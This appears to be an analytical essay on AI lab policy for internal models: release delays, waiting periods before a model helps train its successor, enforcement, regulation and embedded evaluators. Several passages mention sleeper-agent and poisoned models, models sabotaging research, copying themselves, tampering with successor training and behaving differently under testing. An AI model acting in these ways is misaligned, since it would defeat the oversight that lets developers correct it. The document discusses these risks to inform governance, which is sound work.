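Lifland accepts that delaying release helps prevent misuse in the near term. He finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years. Releasing models step by step shows people which risks are real and lets more defenders prepare, while a long delay followed by a sudden jump could catch them unready. He thinks delay is probably bad in the long term, because the worst weapons may be ones that a future superintelligence invents. Protection against those would depend more on how well society had handled the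 whole AI transition than on any particular defence against today's threats.

The answer may depend on the threat. A biological weapon is probably harder to defend against than a cyberattack, but a model that refuses dangerous biology questions hampers defenders less than one that refuses dangerous security questions. A lab could therefore release a model with strict filters for biology and looser ones for security work.

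Lifland also considers a policy of permanent delay, in which labs never release a model that advances the public frontier and defenders always have much better AI than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be very expensive. It would also need discipline, because a lab that later abandoned the policy and released its best model would expose an unprepared public to a large jump in AI capability.

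He thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it speeds up rivals. Powerful AI would arrive sooner, and the leading lab would have a smaller lead. He guesses that the benefits outweigh this, and that labs could reduce the harm by blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

Whether it is safer to release a model depends partly on which harms count. Lifland thought Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it because he did not think it posed a significant risk of global catastrophe. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals would not be a global catastrophe, but someone who wanted to prevent such attacks could accept his whole argument about takeover and still hold the model back.

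Of the three restrictions he complained about, those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 ended within weeks, but Mythos Preview, his main example, was never released to the public.

### What outsiders lose

When a lab holds back a model, independent safety researchers can't study the system whose behaviour matters most or use it to speed up their own work. Lifland expects better AI to help with other problems too, such as working out what is true and reaching agreements between people or countries. Sharing a model with selected researchers, officials and companies would preserve some of these benefits, but he guesses most would be lost.

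The public also loses a chance to prepare. METR's example is that developers of image generators have versions without safeguards that can produce extremely realistic pictures of almost anything. People who know this are harder to fool with a shocking photograph. A published test score might be enough to warn the public in this case, but for many abilities, reading about a model is probably less convincing than using it.

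Public release also limits the power of any one company. If one lab has the only AI that can do the work of thousands of experts, its leaders have an advantage over competitors, customers and governments. When everyone can use the model, that advantage shrinks, though a lab with far more chips can still run many more copies.

### Building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks building it in secret would make people more likely to lose control of AI and would concentrate power.

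Kokotajlo explained the worry about power in an interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. He said that if one to five companies lead, and each runs a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". He added that nobody can currently choose those minds' values, because researchers don't know how to give an AI the values they intend.

He used to think that announcing major advances would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American labs are doing even if the American public doesn't. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants labs to publish their most relevant internal measurements and let employees talk about how the company uses its models. He would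 also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in use inside a lab, so they could look for faults and study alignment.

One commenter replied that this would speed up other companies considerably, because it would show them which research directions work, help them raise money and let them distil the models. The commenter also doubted that labs would be comfortable with the risk of misuse, since they were not sharing models without safeguards even with academics.

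Another commenter argued that the policy should be judged by its effect on the whole industry, so the main question was whether American labs would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. This commenter thought that investors and people in the industry probably already know roughly what is going on, but that everyone else can dismiss it as hype without credible sources. The commenter also argued that 10,000 monitored researchers are a small group when it comes to misuse. The first commenter came to agree about misuse, suggesting that people could read about 0.1% of the transcripts with help from AI, and was sympathetic to the idea that more openness would increase spending on safety.

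Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing as fast as they can only partly answers the worry about speeding them up. Even a company working as hard as possible gains from learning which methods succeed. That is why OpenAI's early knowledge that it could train models to reason in writing was valuable. His measures would help rivals less if labs published what a model can do and how they use it, but not how they trained it.

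### Theft and sabotage

Keeping a model inside a lab protects the public only if the lab can keep it there. Acharya and Delaney conclude in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's security is probably not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers, including states. A country that wants to reach the frontier has a particular reason to steal an internal model, since a model stolen after release would already be months old.

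An August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers compares labs' security with five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Level 1 is enough to stop hobby hackers, and level 5 is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. Google had aligned Gemini 2.5 with level 2. In 2023, a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

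Security experts at major labs similarly told Kokotajlo that the Chinese government had probably infiltrated them already. If so, secrecy may hide a model from American voters and researchers but not from the Chinese government.

A saboteur could do lasting damage without stealing anything. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed all their safety tests and misbehaved only under specific conditions. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to change a model's output. An attacker who corrupted a model used to train later ones could affect every model after it. Lifland expects an accidental fault to spread the same way.

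Labs have few commercial reasons to fix all this alone. Level 5 security would be extremely expensive, slow research and put off staff who like an open workplace. Some of the work, such as repairing widely used free software, would also benefit competitors that hadn't paid for it.

Security has improved since. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. However, an attacker could have found many of these issues first, and the figure does not show how serious they were.

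Employees could also misuse an internal model for ideological or practical reasons, and a model with the wrong goals could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. Unreleased models have already caused security incidents, and OpenAI cited one of them in August when it strengthened its safeguards. METR therefore wants labs to test a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and to secure its trained parameters before building anything more powerful. Even after a lab stops using a model, a thief could take it for as long as the lab stores it.

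Releasing a closed model to the public through the lab's own servers leaves the risk of theft about the same, because customers never receive the model's parameters.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

If faults spread through internal use, a rule could restrict that use directly. Amodei proposes that a lab with a significantly more capable new model have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He wants to draw a line somewhere between routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, and a process in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

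Anthropic's own trial is a 14-day wait for each new model. The wait applies only to research meant to make models more capable, so staff can use the new model for safety and security work immediately, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he may lengthen the wait.

The public will not have the models during the trial because Anthropic has paused general releases. By Lifland's standard, this is still better than delaying release alone, because Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model and the full internal deployment of a frontier model. But the release pause has no end date, while the wait before research lasts two weeks. Unless Anthropic soon improves its misuse filters, insiders will use new models to build better ones long before outsiders can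 examine them.

Because of the wait, a lab has to do research with a slightly older model. If ability doubles every four months, the lab's newest model is about 1.4 times as capable as the one it can use for research with a 60-day wait, but only about 1.08 times as capable with a 14-day wait.

Two analyses estimate how much delay this would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

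| Length of wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | AI research fully automated | about 2 months | Lifland |
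| 60–90 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the lab has to wait again for each new model. It is still modest because researchers keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All six estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. An earlier version of that modelling badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

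Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed 60-day wait would not gain that much time. Lifland calls the wait helpful but too short, and sees some value in Anthropic's trial as practice. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, and that the 60-day wait would delay them far more.

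Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control of its AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. The trial would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. Gould and Bostock get 37 days, less than half as long, because they assume research continues during the wait. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

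### Releasing the model during the wait

Patel supports the waiting period but would add the condition that no lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. A lab could take as long as it needed to make a model honest and add safeguards, and it could make the public version refuse frontier AI research. It could also keep a model unreleased, as long as it didn't use that model to build the next one. He would have allowed Anthropic to use Mythos for AI research only once Fable was also in public use.

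Lifland had suggested much the same thing in a footnote to his June post. He thought that when models were almost able to automate AI research, the best policy would be to release them publicly before using them for that research.

Patel's rule would expose the public to misuse that Amodei's would not. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to build its own successor. He argues that if a lab's monitors cannot catch a user making a biological weapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of AI agents secretly tampering with the next model's training.

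This argument is convincing when the same weakness causes both misuse and loss of control, such as a monitor that can't tell when a model is lying. But the two dangers can have different causes. A model might follow its developers' wishes in research and still be manipulated into helping a criminal. Amodei connects misuse mainly to a developer's safeguards, and loss of control to how carefully the developer trains the model and how well the developer can see what the model is doing. Anthropic's filters could therefore be too weak for a public release even if its own research were under control. Patel's rule would delay that research too, which he would probably consider a benefit.

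It is also unclear how much 90 days of public use without trouble would prove. AdamYedidia, whom Patel's essay largely persuaded, doubts that it would be good evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. Customers mostly give a model ordinary work, and very few of their tasks resemble designing its successor. A serious problem in that time would be a strong warning, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence of safety.

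### Competition

A lab that waits alone could easily fall behind. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter wait of 14 days to pressure from competitors and investors.

A law would solve that problem among American labs, but not with China. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Four months would use up at least a third of that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead allows, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

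Amodei also hopes that responsible practices will spread without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but doubts the wider strategy, because Anthropic sets the example while racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. A 14-day wait might impress a recruit, but a competitor that copied a 90-day wait would give up much more for the goodwill.

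Patel's amendment would change the incentives more than Amodei's proposal. When Tarn, the invented lab from earlier, was well ahead, releasing its model was worth $270 million a month. Holding it back was worth $550 million, with $400 million from exclusive use in research and $150 million saved on launching. If Tarn couldn't use an unreleased model to build the next one, it would lose most of the $400 million. Holding back would then be worth little more than $150 million, so Tarn would release the model.

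The same incentive could make Tarn hurry, because every week spent on safeguards before release would also delay its own use of the model for research. A regulator would have to make sure Tarn didn't skip tests. Foreign rivals not covered by the law could also use the public model during the 90 days when its maker could not. Blocking requests for help with frontier AI research would help, but a good programming model would still be useful for building AI.

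### Enforcement

Officials would first have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. A lab would not cross a limit until it was better able to understand and monitor its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, so a lab could make a model much better at research after pretraining without changing its loss.

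*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for enforcing a wait. To start each wait, a lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would last ten days at first and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together.

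The lab could keep training the model in the meantime. The proposal allows this because a ban on training would give labs a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. A lab that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

A hash shows which model a lab submitted, but not whether staff used it early. An auditor would need reliable records of what ran on the lab's computers to check that. The exemption for safety work is another possible loophole, because a technique for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable.

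Patel's rule would be easier to check in one respect, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. But outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the model the lab used for research. A company could release a weaker version, wait 90 days and then use a stronger one to build the successor. Hashes could help here too, if an auditor used them to compare the public model with the one used inside the lab.

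*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that governments will eventually try to control the speed of AI development, and that they will use a flawed method unless someone works out a better one first. Anthropic's trial could provide some of the details for a better method if the company recorded which tasks the 14-day rule blocked and what problems it found during each wait. METR's staff already assess Anthropic's safety practices from inside the company, so they could check those records.

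## What do outsiders learn about models they cannot use?

To enforce a waiting period, an auditor would have to see what a lab runs on its own computers. Hardly anyone outside the labs can see that now. Outsiders rely on a few legal reporting duties, whatever labs choose to publish, small teams of evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and leaks.

### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover at least some models that only a lab's staff can use. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper describe the relevant provisions, as they stood in January 2026, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

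California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest frontier labs to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, each lab must cover risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A lab must also review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

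Every quarter, these labs must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, though officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. After a critical safety incident, a lab has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The lab must include whether the incident involved internal use.

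The public gets the framework, plus a transparency report when a lab deploys a new frontier model. But SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so a lab doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its staff use. By that definition, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, when its partners got access, and not on 24 February, when its staff did.

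New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, has nearly identical rules on internal use. It gives labs only 72 hours to report most critical incidents. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew their registration every two years. The act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state".

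The EU's rules are harder to apply to internal models, but they probably cover a new model once a lab connects it to its own code and tools, although this reading is untested. The AI Act regulates a general-purpose model once a company has "placed" it on the market, which sounds like a public release. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also "should be considered to be placed on the market" when the company that made it builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".

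The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers, for example, systems for studying how models work, but not AI used to speed up commercial model development.

A Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can comply. Signatories must assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process.

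That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, it should arguably require the detailed report too. A lab and a regulator could reasonably disagree about this until a court or an official decision settles it.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the detailed report must describe the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Regulators can therefore learn how a lab used a model internally, though possibly months after that use began. The table compares the rules.

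| Information | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the lab manages risk | Published framework | Published framework | High-level framework for regulators |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | Detailed report for regulators when a model is placed on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

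### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three ways in which internal models can escape the oversight that lawmakers intended.

It is often unclear whether a rule applies. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a lab could decide that its use doesn't qualify. Anthropic has described Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which presumably counts as extensive. A harder case would be if 30 researchers at Tarn, the invented lab from earlier, ran 10,000 copies of a model for a month. Few people would be using the model, but it would be doing an enormous amount of work, and the laws don't specify whether "extensive" refers to the number of users or the amount of work.

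The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. In Kwon and Casper's example, a lab assesses an internal model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the model may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new report under the lab's own criteria. Under Europe's code, access to more tools or computing power is a reason to update an assessment, but the company still judges whether a change matters.

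Regulators also can't find out for themselves what a lab is running. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Senate, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model the bill covered. A company could use a powerful model internally for years without complying, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

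This circular problem matters less for OpenAI or Anthropic, because everyone already knows they build frontier models. But officials don't know which models these companies have internally or what those models can do. They won't find out from New York's register, which will list developers rather than models. They also can't check the quarterly summaries, because the summaries don't have to include the test results behind them.

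Regulators could make the scope clearer by regulating a system according to what it does, for example if a company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. They would still depend on the company to describe that work honestly. A limit on how much computing power a lab uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but the amount of computing power doesn't reliably show how dangerous the model is.

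A few outsiders have gained more information since January, though these developments don't settle what the laws cover. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first assessment of internal risks across several companies and had access to the strongest models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the US government agreed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Officials wanted to understand the security risks before the models reached the market.

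President Trump's June order on voluntary government reviews required officials to complete a framework for them by 1 August. They met the deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The government may therefore learn much more about unreleased models while the public can't read the rules for reviewing them.

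### What labs publish by choice

Labs publish more about internal models than these laws require. Anthropic reported that staff using Mythos Preview estimated an average fourfold productivity gain. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used Codex "to monitor and debug the training run" for Codex releases. In November, it also published figures on its models' perplexity over time, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed as an excellent sign. Perplexity is closely related to the pretraining loss that Anthropic had published.

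The company decides what goes into these documents, so it can leave out the result that would worry readers most even if everything it includes is accurate. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't confirm much beyond what a developer chooses to disclose. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can use the record of a published statement if it later turns out to be false. That risk deters a lab only if it expects someone to discover the falsehood.

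The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR also read, was worded less certainly, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

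METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was true, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. But someone who read only that wording might have thought the speed-up was well below two.

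In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed overall that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for saying so without access to the private report.

### What embedded evaluators can see

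Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough:

- Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment, long before release. A model might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
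- The danger depends partly on the company. A test of the model alone does not reveal whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or how staff respond to bad behaviour.
- Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave differently.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is Apollo's main example, because it happened too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it.

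Amodei proposed in September that every frontier lab give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access without waiting for other companies.

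Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started independent evaluations with METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. The update argues that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it examines.

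One example is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data (Bot Mutiny gives these details).

News reports appeared to conflict on METR's independence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can remove confidential evidence from what METR publishes, and it removed most of the key evidence from the study of Anthropic's progress. METR was free to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

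Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much of the case is missing, but they have to trust METR about the missing part. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR would lose its reputation for independence if it endorsed a claim the evidence didn't support.

OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less freedom. Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme's first phase much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. OpenAI gives each group only what its assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers.

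| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
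| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain an evaluation's limits as essential and calls it "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

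OpenAI also restricts what evaluators can report from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also excludes much of what Shlegeris most wants to know about a lab. An evaluator who spends four months beside OpenAI's staff will form a view of how managers respond to bad news. The evaluator will rarely have records that prove this view, and a company is unlikely to confirm an unflattering opinion of its own leadership.

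Independence is also a matter of degree. Mowshowitz calls all four groups good choices but thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and he leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives. He also says former OpenAI safety researchers found the programme's conditions unacceptable.

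Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining. Even a review that short could be useful, because a flaw in the tests could affect every model OpenAI uses them on. But once the reviewers leave, they can't tell the public what OpenAI does next. Models can change between assessments, and only continuing access would solve that problem.

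*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding about the company's conduct, where it mainly protects the company.

Other labs are under little pressure to match even this. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that creates no legally binding rules (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism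 and police yourselves."

According to Anthropic, companies that joined the Accord pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei thinks the Accord calls for steps similar to those he advocates. But a company could hire an auditor for a short review without giving anyone the access an employee has. OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but objects that OpenAI no longer mentions Altman's stronger promise.

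Nuclear power plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note. AI evaluators, by contrast, are on site because a company invited them and agreed in advance what they could look at. Amodei has since called for new legislation with five elements, one of which is embedded evaluators. That would make it harder for a company to end their access after a bad report.

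### What a useful disclosure would contain

Existing laws require labs to report on internal risks but give little guidance on which facts to include. Charnock and colleagues propose a list in four categories. The table gives examples of each kind of fact, the main danger of publishing it, and a way to reduce that danger.

| Category | Examples | Danger of publishing | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
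| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and what share of the lab's internal AI use goes to them | Rivals learn about research plans | Publish later, or give proportions instead of amounts |
| Usage | Which tasks models do and how long they work without direction | Rivals copy the lab's methods | Publish a general summary and give details to evaluators |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors models and tests those monitors | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to avoid detection | Send sensitive details through secure channels |
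| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access and how staff report problems | Weak rules embarrass the company | Let outsiders review them confidentially |

Some safety information is much less sensitive than the table suggests. A lab can explain how it trains a model to behave well without revealing where its monitors are weak. Letting experts examine the monitors can also improve them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around non-public safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened those safeguards.

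Charnock and colleagues prioritise four questions for labs unwilling to answer everything: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, which worrying behaviours the lab watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Tarn can illustrate the last of these. In the first quarter of the year, Tarn makes 2,000 changes to the code and data it uses for training, and its experts review 1,200 of them, or 60%. In the second quarter, Tarn 5 starts writing most of the changes. The total rises to 4,000, but the experts still review only 1,200, or 30%. That leaves 2,800 changes unreviewed, up from 800, which gives Tarn 5 more chances to pass on any hidden fault it has.

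Tarn could publish only the two percentages, which would show outsiders that human oversight had become much thinner without telling rivals anything about the changes themselves. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Tarn's experts were doing less or its models were doing more. Publishing the totals would make that clear, but it would also reveal to rivals that Tarn was changing its training process twice as fast. Tarn could instead give the totals to a regulator in confidence, along with a list of which parts of the process go unreviewed. The regulator could then check whether the experts were spending their time on the riskiest changes or the easiest.

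Rivals might learn something even from the percentages, because a sudden fall would suggest that a new model had started doing research. Tarn could publish the percentages three months late to give rivals less warning, but everyone else would get less warning too, and by then Tarn might have replaced the model the figures described.

Charnock and colleagues want labs to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a lab can use AI in important ways unrelated to any particular release. Most of the work would come at the start, when a lab would have to list its internal models and where it uses them, if it didn't already have such a list.

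The proposal could backfire, because a lab that revealed a large shift of computing power to its own research might push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues reply that labs can publish general or normalised figures and give anything more sensitive to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

That reply works for technical details but less well for the main fact. If Tarn truthfully reports that AI now does most of its research, rivals will care more about that than about the exact percentage. Keeping it confidential would prevent rivals from learning it from Tarn's report, but the public wouldn't learn it either. How much this matters depends on what rivals already know. An investment fund's leaked letter estimated that a third of all Claude use was Anthropic's own, so competitors may hear about such shifts anyway. In that case, publication would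 mainly inform people without contacts in the industry.

Two other side effects would be harder to notice. A lab that has to publish its failures may look for them less carefully, and a lab with mediocre safeguards may use a rival's worse ones to justify not improving. Confidential reviews reduce the first problem, but the public then has to trust the reviewer.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

Outsiders have learned some of the most important facts about unreleased models without a lab's permission. Sources told Reuters about Q* in 2023, the existence of Mythos Preview leaked in March 2026, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November about internal models they considered unsafe to release. Leaks can reveal what a company would never put in a report, but readers usually can't see the evidence, and sources choose what to pass on just as companies do.

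SB 53 gives some employees a safer way to raise concerns. Large labs must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report every month on the investigation. The law protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who builds training software and notices something dangerous may not qualify. New York's law has no equivalent protections.

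An employee also has to recognise that something is wrong, know that it matters to a regulator and accept that speaking up could damage their career. Kwon and Casper still consider whistleblower protection essential because, for a purely internal model, staff may be the only people who can tell the authorities that a company has broken the rules. Labs limit who can see sensitive projects, so very few people could be in a position to do so.

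Outsiders learn less from financial results. Anthropic's third-quarter figures showed that it had spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, but investors can't tell from that which models were running on the chips.
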